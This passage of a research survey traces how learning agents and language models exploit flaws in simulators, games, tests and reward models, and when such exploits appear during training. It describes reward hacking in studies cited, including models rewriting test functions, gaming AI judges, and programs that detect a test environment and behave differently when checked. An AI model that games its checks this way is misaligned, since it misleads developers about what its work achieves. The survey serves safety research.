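Adrian Thompson's earlier experiment with a reconfigurable chip shows how obscure these influences can be. After 5,000 generations, evolution produced a circuit that could tell a high-frequency signal from a lower one, as Thompson had hoped. But it worked only at the temperature of the laboratory and depended on quirks of that particular chip. When Thompson disabled parts that had no connection to the main circuit, the circuit performed worse, apparently because those parts had been influencing it electromagnetically.

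Reinforcement learning has also surprised the operators of a real machine, a tokamak, which confines hot plasma with magnetic coils. A team from DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center trained a controller that kept the plasma stable for two seconds, which the physicists had thought impossible. The controller did this by using coils meant for a different purpose, which put heavy mechanical strain on the machine. Martin Riedmiller, a lead researcher on the project, recalled that the physicists asked the team not to use the strategy again because they feared it would eventually break the equipment. The team removed those coils from the controller's available actions and retrained it successfully.

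The evolved radio used stray radio waves, a resource its designers had not included. Keeping them out would have meant shielding the circuit or changing the test, and someone would first have had to work out where the signal came from. The tokamak controller used coils that its designers had given it, but they had left out the drawbacks of using those coils. They could fix this just by removing a few actions.

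### What carries over from evolution

Apart from the tokamak controller and the humanoids, these cases come from evolutionary algorithms. Such an algorithm usually gives each candidate one score for a whole trial, without crediting individual actions. It therefore needs no value function, so poor value estimates cannot hinder it as they can a reinforcement-learning agent.

Evolution can also change the body, whereas most reinforcement-learning agents have to work with the body they are given. Sims's towers exploited their simulator by growing tall, and Cheney's tiny robots exploited theirs by shedding cells. Because an affordance depends on the body, evolution in these experiments changed which options existed as well as searching among them.

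Discoveries also spread differently in evolution than in reinforcement learning. A creature with a mutation that makes it twitch can do so in every trial and leave many twitching descendants, so the behavior may take over a population within a few generations. When a PPO agent makes a lucky movement once, the algorithm raises the probability of that movement slightly, and the agent may not repeat it for a long time. How quickly an exploit spreads in an evolutionary experiment is therefore weak evidence of how abruptly it would appear in reinforcement learning.

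Evolution and reinforcement learning can exploit the same simulator flaws. If a simulator gives energy to a part that twitches, it will do so whichever method chose the twitch. Dharna and colleagues note that when researchers later let reinforcement learning alter an agent's body, it produced exploits closely related to Sims's falling towers. They also compare the humanoid on its hips with the robot on its elbows. But Batra's algorithm combined reinforcement learning with an archive much like the one Cully and colleagues used, so that resemblance may owe as much to the archive as to anything evolution and reinforcement learning have in common.

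### How the stories were collected

Most of these cases are known because researchers put out calls for them. Lehman and colleagues sent a call to mailing lists for research on digital evolution and chose what they call a "greatest hits" collection from the replies. The contributors of the chosen stories became co-authors. Dharna and colleagues posted their call on social media and in their own networks, and wrote directly to researchers who had already told them a suitable story, for example "over drinks at a conference". The ten cases that are not new came from interviews, papers and other public sources.

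Both teams checked the stories, and Dharna and colleagues promised contributors they could read the text before publication. Technical details can still be wrong, as in the description of Batra's algorithm.

A story gets into a collection only if someone saw the behaviour, found it surprising, remembered it and reported it, and the editors then chose it. Dharna and colleagues asked for cases in which AI surprised its creators, especially in ways that might seem unsafe, and pointed contributors to a sample story as an example of the "surprise factor". People don't submit ordinary runs, such as one in which a humanoid simply learned to walk. The 90 stories that Lehman and colleagues received might have come from 900 projects or from 90,000, and in the second case surprises would be a hundred times rarer.

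The collections are also biased toward undercounting exploits. Lehman and colleagues argue that researchers usually treat an exploit as a nuisance, fix it and publish only the final, successful experiment. Many cases must have gone unrecorded, and others unnoticed. Because of these opposing biases, the collections neither support nor refute Dharna and colleagues' claim that creativity and mischief are "the rule and not the exception" for AI agents. Lehman and colleagues suggest surveying researchers about how often they are surprised, which would at least provide a denominator for estimating how common these cases are.

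One experiment in their collection does report what share of its populations succeeded. Richard Lenski and colleagues let populations of self-copying programs evolve, and about half evolved a difficult logical function that tests whether two 32-bit numbers are equal. In several cases the path to it included harmful mutations, two of which halved the program's fitness. Because the researchers were looking for this function and rewarded it, the result does not indicate how often evolution finds something that nobody expected.

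There is even less information about when exploits were found, and not all of it suggests late discovery. In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier. He expected this to take many generations, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost immediately. They applied a force so large that the number overflowed, and the simulator sometimes recorded it as zero, which counted as a perfectly gentle landing.

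Scores can also jump abruptly for reasons unrelated to how a population or an agent learns. In an experiment on automatic program repair, many perfect solutions suddenly appeared after several generations. One program had deleted the files that contained the correct answers, and without those files, the test gave every program a perfect score.

Charles Ofria's experiment comes closest to a late discovery. Ofria was also studying self-copying programs and wanted to prevent them from evolving to copy faster. After every mutation, the system measured the new program's copying rate in a separate test environment and deleted the program if it was faster than its parent. Copying rates stayed level at first, then unexpectedly began to rise. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the programs had evolved to recognise them and stop copying during the test. Lehman and colleagues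 do not report how many generations the plateau lasted.

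## Glitches in video games, found by accident and by search

Researchers who build their own simulator can fix a flaw that an agent finds, and later agents then train in a different environment. Commercial video games change less. Researchers still train agents on Atari games from the early 1980s, running the original code, so when a new agent finds a glitch in one, every earlier agent trained on that game had the same option and missed it. Researchers can then investigate what the successful agent had that the others lacked.

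The accidental finds have the same selection bias as the physics stories. Game companies have since begun to train agents specifically to find glitches, and one study of this work also reports the runs that found nothing new.

### Within reach of ordinary agents

In the Atari game Q*bert, a character hops around a pyramid of cubes to change their colour, and finishing the pyramid leads to the next round. In 2018 Patryk Chrabaszcz, Ilya Loshchilov and Frank Hutter trained networks to play it with a simple evolutionary algorithm. One network finished the first round and then hopped about, apparently at random. The cubes began to blink and the score climbed to nearly a million points without the second round starting, for reasons the researchers could not explain. The network needed only enough skill to finish one round. The algorithm evaluated each network by its total score, so it did not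 have to identify which hops had set off the glitch.

The StarCraft II agents that walked off and left the fighting to the game's built-in AI needed even less skill. Each agent controlled one unit, and the task was to win small battles by coordinating. Jakob Foerster, one of the researchers, told Dharna and colleagues that rewards were rising and the team thought training was going to plan until they looked at the agents' behaviour. The team then changed the boundary rules so that the built-in AI no longer took over.

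Agents are much more likely to walk in one direction by chance than to coordinate an attack, so they may have found the way out early in training. The published account does not give the training step. The order of the two StarCraft exploits is also unclear. Dharna and colleagues place the walkouts after the fix for the shield exploit, whereas Foerster recalls them from the first experiments without the extra reward for damage, and those experiments may or may not have come after the fix.

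In Road Runner, the player controls a bird that eats seed while a coyote chases it. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) describes an exploit that it credits to earlier work by Marc Bellemare and colleagues. If the bird dies at a precise moment, it has to repeat part of Level 1. Agents learned to get it killed at that moment because they scored more on Level 1 than on Level 2, which takes a long time to master.

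The exploit thus depended on the agent's weakness at Level 2 as well as on the rules of the game. Dying is the better choice whenever the agent expects more points from replaying part of Level 1 than from going on to Level 2. An agent that has hardly played Level 2 expects few points there, and if it keeps dying on Level 1, it never gets the practice it needs to score more. Saunders and colleagues call this a local optimum in which a human player would never get stuck.

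Their experiment also produced a rare record of when a late exploit appeared. They wanted an agent to learn the game without ever dying on Level 1. For the first few hours, a person watched the game and overrode any action that was about to kill the bird. The researchers then trained a second network to imitate those decisions and take over the blocking. With an early version of this network, the death rate stayed very low for most of the run, apart from a few spikes. After 16 million frames, it rose almost to the level of an agent with no blocking.

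Videos showed that the agent had found another way to die. It ran along the very top of the screen to the right corner and waited there for the coyote. Saunders and colleagues presume that the blocking network failed because this position looks so different from others. The earlier spikes in deaths coincided with lower reward, so they were failures of the blocking rather than first uses of the exploit. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting errors in the network's training examples and then retrained it, and the death rate fell by a factor of 20.

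The agent may have started late because the blocking network had closed off the usual ways of dying, so it had to find a gap by random exploration. Saunders and colleagues plot only one agent, so the curve doesn't show how much the starting point would vary between runs. In preliminary experiments with an even earlier blocking network, the agent found different gaps.

In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, an agent scored highly without exploiting a glitch. The game awarded points for hitting targets along the course, as its makers intended, but the researchers wrongly assumed that a high score would mean a well-run race. Their agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, rammed other boats and never finished, yet the agent scored 20 per cent more than human players on average. Dharna and colleagues report a similar outcome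 from a NetHack competition in 2021, where many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and killed monsters instead of descending.

The same thing can happen with a reward that researchers invent themselves. A programmer named Whidden trained an agent on Pokémon Red and rewarded it for reaching screens unlike any it had seen before. The agent soon left the starting room, as he had hoped, but then stayed in one part of the first town, where moving water, flowers and passers-by kept producing slightly new images. Without changing the game, Whidden raised the amount of difference that counted as new, and the agent moved on.

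### Within reach only of stronger agents

Montezuma's Revenge is an Atari game in which an explorer collects keys and treasure in a maze of dangerous rooms. Rewards are far apart, and for years agents explored little of the game. Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2021) argue in *First return, then explore* that one reason is the random actions agents take to explore. An agent has to repeat a long series of moves to get back to a distant room, and random actions along the way often ruin the attempt. If it acts at random 1 per cent of the time and every random action is fatal, it will complete 500 moves in a row in only 0.7 per cent of attempts (0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.007).

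Their algorithm, Go-Explore, keeps an archive of the situations it has reached. It picks one, restores the saved state of the game, and then acts at random, adding any new situations to the archive. In a second phase, it trains a policy, using the best recorded games as demonstrations. When Ecoffet and colleagues organised the archive by room, position, level and keys held, the resulting policies averaged 1,731,645 points, compared with a previous best average of 11,618 under comparable conditions.

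Scores that high exposed an error that earlier agents had scored far too low to trigger. Above one million, the score overflows, restarting from zero because it no longer fits in the space reserved for it. The Arcade Learning Environment, the standard software for connecting Atari games to learning agents, counted the drop as a reward of minus one million. The overflow was a glitch but not an exploit, because it reduced the agent's reward. Ecoffet and colleagues corrected the error. Without the correction, an agent trained on the raw reward would have had an incentive to stop scoring just short of a million.

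A second error in the same software, absent from the original game, prevents a player on its last life from moving to the next level. It affected a version of Go-Explore that returns to archived situations by playing its way there with a trained policy. Losing a life carried no penalty, so the agent learned to sacrifice lives to get past hazards or return to a room's entrance sooner. It often reached the treasure room on its last life and could go no further. An agent too weak to reach that room would not have encountered the error. The researchers solved the problem by ending the episode at the first death.

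This version of Go-Explore also shows how skill affects discovery. Each time the agent returned to an archived situation, a coin toss decided whether it explored with random actions or with its trained policy, directed toward a new goal. At the start of training both methods found new situations equally often, but over the whole run the policy found about four times as many. This is direct evidence that skill helps discovery, which the hide-and-seek transfer tests left unclear, although the agent found new situations rather than glitches.

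In *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization*, Mhammedi and Cohan (2026) used a different search method and found a previously undocumented glitch in Montezuma's Revenge. They ran many copies of the game side by side, in four groups. Each copy took mostly repetitive random actions for a few steps. If it lost a life, it restarted from the position of its group's leader, the copy with the highest score or, in a tie, the one in the least familiar situation. At intervals the whole group moved to the leader's position. They trained a policy only after the search, from the recorded games. When they chose the leader at random instead, the search never got past the first level.

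The glitch occurs in a room that appears on every level and contains a torch and a rolling skull. If the explorer jumps left off a rope while carrying a key and touches the platform where the skull rolls, the key disappears and the player receives a reward. The key in the first room comes back after a while, so the explorer can fetch it and repeat the trick indefinitely.

Such a loop is especially harmful to a search that keeps copying the highest-scoring game, because it can keep the whole population on one level. Mhammedi and Cohan therefore wrote a detector that checks, whenever a reward arrives, whether the explorer is in that room and has just jumped off the rope. If so, the search treats that copy of the game as dead. The detector works only for this trick in this room, and they had to see the trick before they could write it.

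The glitch had been in the game since 1984. Ecoffet and colleagues alone had searched the game 50 times with their general-purpose archive, using 2 billion frames each time. Although the glitch was undocumented, earlier agents may have used it unnoticed, since researchers seldom watch more than a small share of their agents' games. Mhammedi and Cohan ran 100 searches but do not say in how many the glitch appeared, or when, so we cannot tell whether their method finds it easily or found it by luck.

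In another loop that was already well known, a certain sequence of actions in the treasure room lets the agent collect 1,000 points repeatedly without moving to the next level. When testing their policies, Mhammedi and Cohan discard any game with 30 or more such rewards in a row. They allow agents to exploit the returning key in the ordinary way. Some of their best policies wait near the first room until the key reappears instead of collecting keys elsewhere, and so finish levels faster. The researchers regard this as a feature of the game, because some levels need the first room's key several times. A learning algorithm doesn't distinguish points gained through a feature from points gained through a bug, so people have to decide which is which.

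The NetHack agent Motif found an exploit through a longer chain of events. Martin Klissarov and colleagues used a language model's judgements of what looks like progress in the game to build a reward model, a network that scores each situation. They then trained an agent on those scores. In one test, the agent had to find the Oracle, a character located between the fourth and ninth levels of the dungeon. Earlier methods had often failed, but Motif succeeded in 40 per cent of attempts.

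When the researchers looked at the games, they saw that the agent was staying on the first level instead of going down to the Oracle. It hunted for a monster called a yellow mold, killed it and ate it. In NetHack this causes hallucinations, which change the appearance of every monster on the screen at each step. Often, a monster beside the agent eventually looked like the Oracle. The success check used only the symbol on the neighbouring square, so it recorded a win.

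A rough calculation shows why waiting works. If a hallucinated monster takes on one of 300 appearances at random at each step, the chance that it looks like the Oracle is 1 in 300 per step. Over 300 steps beside the agent, the chance that this happens at least once is 1 − (299/300)³⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. The wait is shorter with more monsters nearby.

Earlier algorithms trained in the same environment had not found this route. An agent had to eat a particular monster and then survive next to others, and the task gave no reward for these steps until the false Oracle appeared. Klissarov and colleagues suspect that the language model's guidance led their agent to explore more deeply and so encounter rarer parts of the game. That is plausible, but Dharna and colleagues present it as speculation. This could be tested directly by counting how often agents with and without the guidance eat a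 yellow mold before any of them has received the reward.

### When earlier training decides the outcome

Motif's guidance seems to have made it possible for an agent to reach a glitch, whereas in Minecraft the choice of training data kept an agent away from one. OpenAI's Video PreTraining (VPT) produced agents that play with a keyboard and mouse, as people do. The team first trained a network on a small set of recordings to infer which keys a player had pressed from the change between two video frames. They used this network to label a huge collection of online Minecraft videos, and trained a policy to imitate the players. They then used reinforcement learning to improve the policy on particular tasks, such as obtaining a diamond.

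Getting a diamond requires a long series of tools, beginning with a crafting table, and the agent received a reward for obtaining items along the way. If a player clicks an item in the recipe book and closes the inventory before the crafting grid has filled, a glitch in the game's menus puts the item in the inventory without crafting it or using any materials. The player cannot do anything with the item, but the reward code counted it as obtained.

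An agent that started from the general imitation policy learned to collect rewards for these phantom items. Without a real crafting table, it could not make even a wooden pickaxe, one of the easier tools. A second agent, trained in the same game with the same glitch and reward, did not develop the habit of collecting rewards for phantom items. It started from a policy trained on the first few minutes of human games, in which players constantly make tables and simple tools.

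The researchers' explanation is that the second agent already knew how to make real items and could therefore earn the later rewards that depend on them. A simplified comparison makes the point clearer. Suppose a phantom table reliably earns a reward of 1 and nothing more. A real table also earns 1, but the agent manages to build it in only a fraction s of attempts, and it then earns an average of F in later rewards. The real table is the better choice when

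s(1 + F) > 1

F has to be greater than 1 if the agent succeeds half the time, and greater than 9 if it succeeds one time in ten. An unskilled agent also earns little from a table once it has one, so both terms favour the glitch at first and the intended method later.

Dharna and colleagues add that a skilled agent that comes across the glitch again will tend to abandon it, because the phantom item doesn't help it progress. On this account, greater skill gives an agent access to glitches that are hard to reach, such as the false Oracle, but can make others not worth using because normal play brings more reward, as it would for a Road Runner agent that became good at Level 2.

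### Looking for glitches on purpose

An agent that finds a glitch in a commercial game before release saves the developers work. Bergdahl, Gordillo and colleagues (2021) tested this idea at the game company Electronic Arts in *Augmenting Automated Game Testing with Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Studios already used scripted characters to test their games, but these usually follow a navigation mesh, a map of the places where characters are supposed to walk. A character that follows the mesh will not try to walk through a wall, so it will miss any wall that players can pass through.

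The team built small test levels with known faults. In one, a wall had no collision mesh, the invisible shape that stops characters from passing through. The team trained agents with PPO, rewarding them for getting closer to a goal and penalizing them equally for moving away. The scripted character took the long way around the wall. The learning agents were spread evenly over the map after 5 million steps, and by the end of training they were walking through the wall.

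Another level had five spots where a player would get stuck. The team plotted where the agents were when their time ran out, and all five spots stood out on the plot. This method needs no reward for finding bugs because it uses the agents' failures to locate them. Bergdahl and colleagues estimate that their setup tried as many actions per second as 3,000 human players.

In a third level, one goal lay beyond two thin ledges and needed precise jumps. Agents reached it only at the end of training. This route was intended and the level had no planted bug, so agents can find difficult options late even when those options aren't glitches.

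When researchers plant faults in a game, they know what there is to find and can tell when an agent misses one. But they also choose the agent's reward and observations, which can make the faults easier to find. For example, an agent rewarded for approaching a goal can easily find a missing wall on the way to it. These tests provide little evidence about whether agents can find kinds of faults that nobody thought to plant.

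*Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery* (Fuchs, Gosselin-Grant and colleagues, 2026), also from Electronic Arts, describes a search for weaknesses in the computer-controlled goalie of a real game, a development version of the ice hockey title NHL 26. The agent controlled a single forward, using the same buttons and sticks as a human player. It received a reward for each goal and smaller rewards for bringing the puck closer and for taking promising shots. The researchers let it act only once every five frames and smoothed its stick movements, so that people could also use any trick it found.

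Fuchs and colleagues first ran ordinary reinforcement learning 20 times, with different random starting conditions. Each run ended when the agent scored in 90 per cent of attempts or stopped improving, which took between 16 minutes and two and a half hours. All 20 agents learned one of two tricks. Nine took a snapshot from the left of the goal, and 11 took a backhand shot from the right. They explain that an algorithm that looks for the highest reward will keep arriving at the same few best solutions. Developers would have to fix those weaknesses before the agents had any incentive to find another.

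### Taking away the reward for old tricks

The team's method, called RAID, does this without changing the game. It trains agents one after another and withholds the reward for anything that resembles an earlier agent's trick. After each agent finishes training, the program lets it score 100 goals and records the average position of the shot and the most common type of shot. Call this pair a strategy. A later goal earns a reward only if, for every strategy on the list,

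shot type is different, or distance from the recorded position > 2 metres

The next agent starts from scratch under this narrower reward. If it finds a strategy that scores at least 10 per cent of the time, the program adds the strategy to the list too. The rule does not change while an agent is training, so each agent faces an ordinary learning problem. The quality diversity methods behind the footless humanoid also search for variety, but they maintain many solutions at once. Fuchs and colleagues chose a simple sequence so that game testers without training in machine learning could understand and adjust it.

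In two experiments, the first ten agents found ten different strategies, including both tricks from the ordinary runs. One experiment continued to 30 agents and took 48 hours. Nineteen of the 30 found a strategy that passed the 10 per cent threshold, but only three of the last 11 did. When the researchers first showed their results to the game's developers, six of the strategies matched exploits that human testers had found in sessions lasting hours. The study used an outdated version of the game in which those exploits still worked.

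Some of the other strategies may be legitimate ways to score. RAID cannot distinguish these from exploits, so a person has to review the list. The company did not reveal which six were exploits, to avoid helping players cheat, so outsiders cannot check the match.

The agents also found a way to score without shooting, which the researchers had not imagined. The program was designed to find unforeseen options, but it recorded a strategy only when the agent took a shot. It therefore left these goals off the list at first, and later agents could keep earning rewards for them. The team had to extend its definition of a strategy to include goals scored without a shot.

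One agent learned to shoot from two different places, depending on where it started. The program recorded the average position, and about a third of the agent's shots fell outside the two-metre circle around that point. Later agents could still earn rewards for those shots, so the list may have more entries than there are distinct tricks.

RAID's rule, the locked ramps in hide-and-seek and the blocking network in Road Runner all made an inferior option worth learning by stopping a better one from working. The hockey study provides the cleanest evidence, because 20 runs without the restriction show what agents do while the better options remain.

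### What a clean search leaves open

The 20 ordinary runs alone are not enough to conclude that the goalie had only two weaknesses. If each run has a probability p of finding a certain trick, the chance that 20 independent runs all miss it is (1 − p)²⁰. For p = 0.14, this is about 5 per cent. Twenty runs that all miss a trick are therefore reasonable evidence against one that a single run would find more than about one time in seven, but not against anything rarer.

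More runs of the same kind would lower that limit but not solve the problem, because bad luck was not the only reason the ordinary agents missed the other strategies. Their algorithm steered them toward whatever scored best, so p for a slightly inferior trick could be close to zero even if the trick was easy to perform. Changing the reward revealed more strategies than repeating the runs did. A thousand ordinary runs would mostly produce the same two familiar shots.

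The same reasoning applies when developers check whether a repair has worked. The two RAID experiments each found at least one strategy that the other missed, even though they used the same game, so a new search after a repair may miss an exploit that still works. Running the old agent again is also inconclusive, because a small change in the goalie's behaviour can make the agent fail without removing the weakness. Fuchs and colleagues therefore recommend that human testers try the old exploit themselves.

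A lack of reported flaws also becomes less reassuring as agents improve. The Oracle task had been used to test earlier algorithms without anyone reporting the hallucination trick, and Montezuma's Revenge had been a standard test for years before Go-Explore pushed the score past a million. In both cases, the flaw had been in the software all along. The earlier tests covered only what those kinds of agents could reach, so a developer who brings a stronger agent to the same game has to test the game again.

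## Experiments that time the appearance of an exploit

A stronger agent may exploit a flaw in its reward that weaker agents never found. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested this with four simulated tasks: driving cars in traffic, setting restrictions during an epidemic, dosing insulin and playing the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine faulty rewards for these tasks, trained agents on them, and scored the agents on the true reward, which represents what the designer wanted.

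### Jumps across model sizes

In one traffic task, self-driving cars have to merge onto a highway full of ordinary drivers. The true reward is for a short average commute, and the faulty one is for a high average speed. Agents with small networks merged and slowed the other traffic slightly. Agents with larger networks kept the self-driving cars stopped on the ramp. The many cars on the highway then never had to brake for them, so the average speed went up, but the passengers on the ramp never reached their destinations.

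As agents grew more capable, the true reward fell for five of the nine faulty rewards, and four of those falls were abrupt. Pan and colleagues call the abrupt falls phase transitions, a physics term for changes such as freezing.

All four transitions are jumps between model sizes, not within one training run. Each point on the graphs is a separate agent, so a jump between two points means the larger agent ended up with a different behaviour from the smaller one. The graphs do not show when in its training the larger agent began to strand cars on the ramp, which could have been almost at the start.

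Only one test varied the length of training. It used the game Riverraid, with a true reward for staying alive while flying smoothly and a faulty reward that gave too little weight to smoothness. Both rewards rose at first, but the true reward fell with further training. This shows that harm can begin partway through a run, although the evidence comes from a single game. Neither of the Riverraid rewards led to a fall in the true reward as networks grew, which suggests that using a bigger network does not have the same effect as training for longer.

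An early comparison of the faulty and true rewards would have given little warning of hacking. Pan and colleagues measured how closely the two agreed across episodes, once in the first 1 per cent of training and again when the faulty reward peaked. Agreement was weaker the second time but still strong in most cases, including ones where agents were hacking.

### When half of all attempts hack

The step-by-step records in *SimHack* show when hacking became established within a run. Its 325 runs cover 33 training recipes, which differ in factors such as model size, learning rate, problem order and the number of attempts per problem. The researchers trained two language models, with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters, to solve programming exercises from the website LeetCode. A program earned 0.5 points if it compiled, and 3 more if it passed either the real tests or a weaker check that served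 as the loophole.

In 305 of the runs, the prompt stated that a function called run_tests() would check the program, but did not show the function. If the model wrote its own run_tests(), the weaker check used that version. In the other 20 runs, the weaker check used only the examples printed in the exercise, so a program could pass by returning the printed answers. A detector labelled every attempt as correct, hacking or other. The researchers set the threshold for onset at half of all attempts.

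The models learned through Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a critic-free method that most of the experiments below also use. The model makes several attempts at each problem, usually 16 here. An attempt's score is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If one attempt earns the full reward through a hack and the other 15 fail, the hack scores 3.9. If eight of the others earn the full reward honestly, the hack scores only 0.9. A successful hack therefore changes the model much more on problems the model can't otherwise solve.

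Running every recipe many times is expensive, so the researchers built a simulator that predicts onset from a few cheaper runs. For each problem, it keeps the probabilities that an attempt will be correct, a hack or something else. At each simulated step, it draws attempts from these probabilities, scores them roughly as GRPO would, and updates the probabilities. For hacking, the update is approximately

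new shift = (1 + ηA) × old shift + ηb

where the shift is how far training has moved the log-odds of hacking on that problem (the logarithm of the chance of a hack divided by the chance of "other"), and η is the learning rate. A amplifies or weakens the shift that training has already produced, and b is a direct push. Both depend on all the problems in the latest batch, so a successful hack on one problem can make hacking more likely on another. A similar formula tracks correct answers. The simulator learns from real runs how attempts determine A and b.

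The researchers fitted the simulator to ten runs of the small model, then used it to predict the median onset in the large model for each of eight recipes. The predictions missed the real medians by 11.3 per cent on average. They put the recipes in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect match. When the researchers instead used five real runs of each recipe to predict five others, the error was 23.5 per cent and the rank correlation was 0.67.

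One recipe, which had a low learning rate, makes both methods look slightly more accurate than they are. Both predicted its onset with an error of exactly zero, probably because most of its runs never reached the threshold and the researchers count such runs as reaching it at the last step. Over the other seven recipes, the methods' average errors are 12.9 and 26.9 per cent.

The larger of these errors shows how much onset depends on chance, since the runs had the same recipe and differed only in their random seeds. Some variation is inevitable when a hack starts out rare. If one attempt in 10,000 is a hack and each step has 256 attempts, the first hack appears after 39 steps on average, but about one run in seven takes more than twice as long.

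In some comparisons, the model that hacked more before training took much longer to reach the point of hacking in half of its attempts. The simulator's arithmetic suggests why. If a hack is a thousandth as likely as "other" at the start, its log-odds have to rise by 6.9 for the two to become equally likely. Doubling the starting rate reduces the required rise by only 0.7, about a tenth, so a training recipe that raises the log-odds a little more slowly can easily cancel that advantage.

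Changing only the order of the problems delayed hacking. The researchers used the simulator to choose four promising orders and tested them in real runs. Hacking began 96.6 per cent later on average than with four simpler orders, such as a random one. Putting easy problems first led to earlier hacking than many of the alternatives. The researchers suggest that this order bunches the hard problems together late in training, when there are few honest solutions to compete with the hack.

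### Rare words and junk answers

The starting rate matters more when everything else stays the same. In Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), a small language model wrote stories about an ancient forest and earned a hidden bonus for using one word. "Forgotten" appeared in 7.8 per cent of stories before training and in half of them after 11 steps. "Midnight", which started at 1.6 per cent, took 18 steps to reach half. "Ocean" and "copper", which started at 0.47 and 0.31 per cent, took 44 and 45 steps. "Tuesday", which started at 0.16 per cent, was just short of half when training stopped at step 100.

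The starting rates of the rarest words are uncertain. They match counts of one, two and three stories in 640, and if they came from those counts, a second sample could easily have ranked the words differently. The broad trend from common to rare words is more reliable.

Prime Intellect also kept the prompt and the hidden word ("silver") the same and changed only how the visible writing task was scored. When an answer had to pass every check to score on the visible task, which the model almost never managed, "silver" appeared in half of all answers after 38 steps. When the score was the average of seven checks and the model could steadily improve, it took 77 steps.

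Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, combined the starting rate with how reliably the exploit is rewarded. Their model solved maths problems, and another language model judged its answers. Such judges sometimes accept junk like a single opening brace or the words "Thought process:". Before training, the researchers measured how often the model produced each of 14 kinds of junk and how often the judge accepted it. They multiplied the two rates by the 256 answers in each step to get each kind's exposure, the expected number of rewarded junk answers per step.

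Exploitation took hold in 12 of the main runs, and each time it began with the pattern with the highest exposure. The pattern the judge accepted most often came first in only six of those runs. The wait was roughly inversely proportional to exposure. Each pattern had earned between 234 and 804 rewards before onset. These onsets are earlier than they would be under *SimHack*'s definition, because Lyu and colleagues required only a rise of five percentage points at two consecutive checks.

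Only 19 of 174,760 answers from the original model contained any of the 14 patterns, so the researchers planted the patterns in its fine-tuning data. Three control runs without planted patterns showed no exploitation in 300 steps, as the exposure formula predicts. At the original rate, even a judge that accepted every answer containing a pattern would have rewarded only about eight such answers in a whole run.

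Some runs settled on one exploit and later switched to another. In four runs with two planted patterns each, the pattern that the model produced more often took hold first, although the judge accepted the other one more often. In three of the four, the other pattern reached onset 10, 20 or 130 steps later and had replaced the first by step 300. This can happen under GRPO because, once nearly every answer uses the first exploit, the group's average reward approaches what that exploit earns, and only a pattern that the judge accepts more often can beat the average. A pattern that was too rare to take hold at first can therefore take over later, provided the model still produces it occasionally.

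### Hacking that stops and returns

Wu and Tang (2026) observed a longer interruption in *From Rebound to Remedy*. They trained two language models, with 3 billion and 4 billion parameters, on medium and hard LeetCode exercises. As in most of the *SimHack* runs, the models could replace the test function, although nothing in the prompt suggested doing so.

From the first training step, the models rewrote the tests in many attempts, but the new tests still contained real checks, which the models' own programs usually failed. Over about ten steps, rewriting became less common and the models mostly tried to solve the exercises, though they seldom succeeded. Rewriting returned at about step 25, now with tests that only printed a message and could not fail, and these rewrites soon dominated. The same sequence occurred with five random seeds for each model.

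The onset step in such a run depends on whether failed hacks count. *SimHack*'s detector counts them, so its rule would have put onset near the start if more than half of the early attempts had rewritten the tests. A rule that counts only successful hacks would put it after step 25. Someone who looked only at steps 10 to 25 might have concluded that the models had stopped hacking.

Wu and Tang suspected that hacking returned because honest solutions earned too little reward. To test this, they capped the number of correct attempts that could contribute to each update, at values from 50 down to 10 out of 256. Lower caps made hacking return sooner in both models. When they used easier exercises instead, the 4-billion-parameter model kept solving them honestly, but the smaller model, which solved fewer, still went back to hacking. The cap experiment is the stronger evidence because it changes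 how much reward comes from honest solutions without changing the exercises.

The origin of the successful version of the hack is less clear. Wu and Tang suggest that the models learned more about what would pass from the period of honest attempts. Alternatively, the models may have produced a few print-only tests from the beginning, and training gradually made them common because they worked. Counting print-only tests in the first 25 steps would help decide between these explanations.

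In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) looked for signs of hacking before it became common. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model on programming problems whose tests could be fooled in three known ways. During training, they showed submitted programs to the model and asked whether each one solved the problem, whether the tests would accept it, and what weakness in the tests it used. Two other language models graded the replies.

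The model's ability to judge correctness passed the researchers' threshold at about step 27, its ability to predict the tests' verdict at step 47, and its ability to explain the exploit at step 103. The onset of hacking, defined as hacking in at least a quarter of attempts at two consecutive checks, came at about step 164. But in one published example, the model was already using an exploit at step 40, with an object that counts as equal to anything the tests compare it with.

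The researchers also copied the model at about step 180, when it was hacking in 40 per cent of attempts, and trained the copy with a reward based on complete tests. After 80 steps, the copy hacked in 3 per cent of attempts, but its answers to the questions had hardly changed. When the researchers brought back the faulty tests, hacking reached the onset threshold again in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. A model that rarely hacks may therefore not have learned an exploit yet, or it may have learned one that currently earns no reward. A model of the second kind can start hacking much faster.

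### Six onsets from step 68 to step 478

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted biases in AI judging. One judge scored each answer on its merits, and a second added a bonus if the answer had a chosen feature: certain words, a particular format, a blessing, or self-praise. They tested all four features with a 4-billion-parameter model on a set of general instructions and a set of medical questions.

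The researchers dated onset by when the average bonus and the feature's frequency among high-scoring answers were both high. They repeated the calculation with 12 pairs of thresholds to avoid relying on one arbitrary threshold. They took the most frequent result as the onset and used the earliest and latest results as its range.

The team also used odds ratios to measure whether good answers tended to have the feature during the first 60 steps, before any hacking. A ratio above 1 means the feature was more common in good answers than in bad ones, and below 1 means the opposite.

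| Rewarded feature | Task | Onset (step) | Range | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blessings | Medical | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 |
| Certain words | Medical | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 |
| Certain words | Instructions | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 |
| Format | Instructions | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 |
| Self-praise | Medical | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 |
| Self-praise | Instructions | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 |

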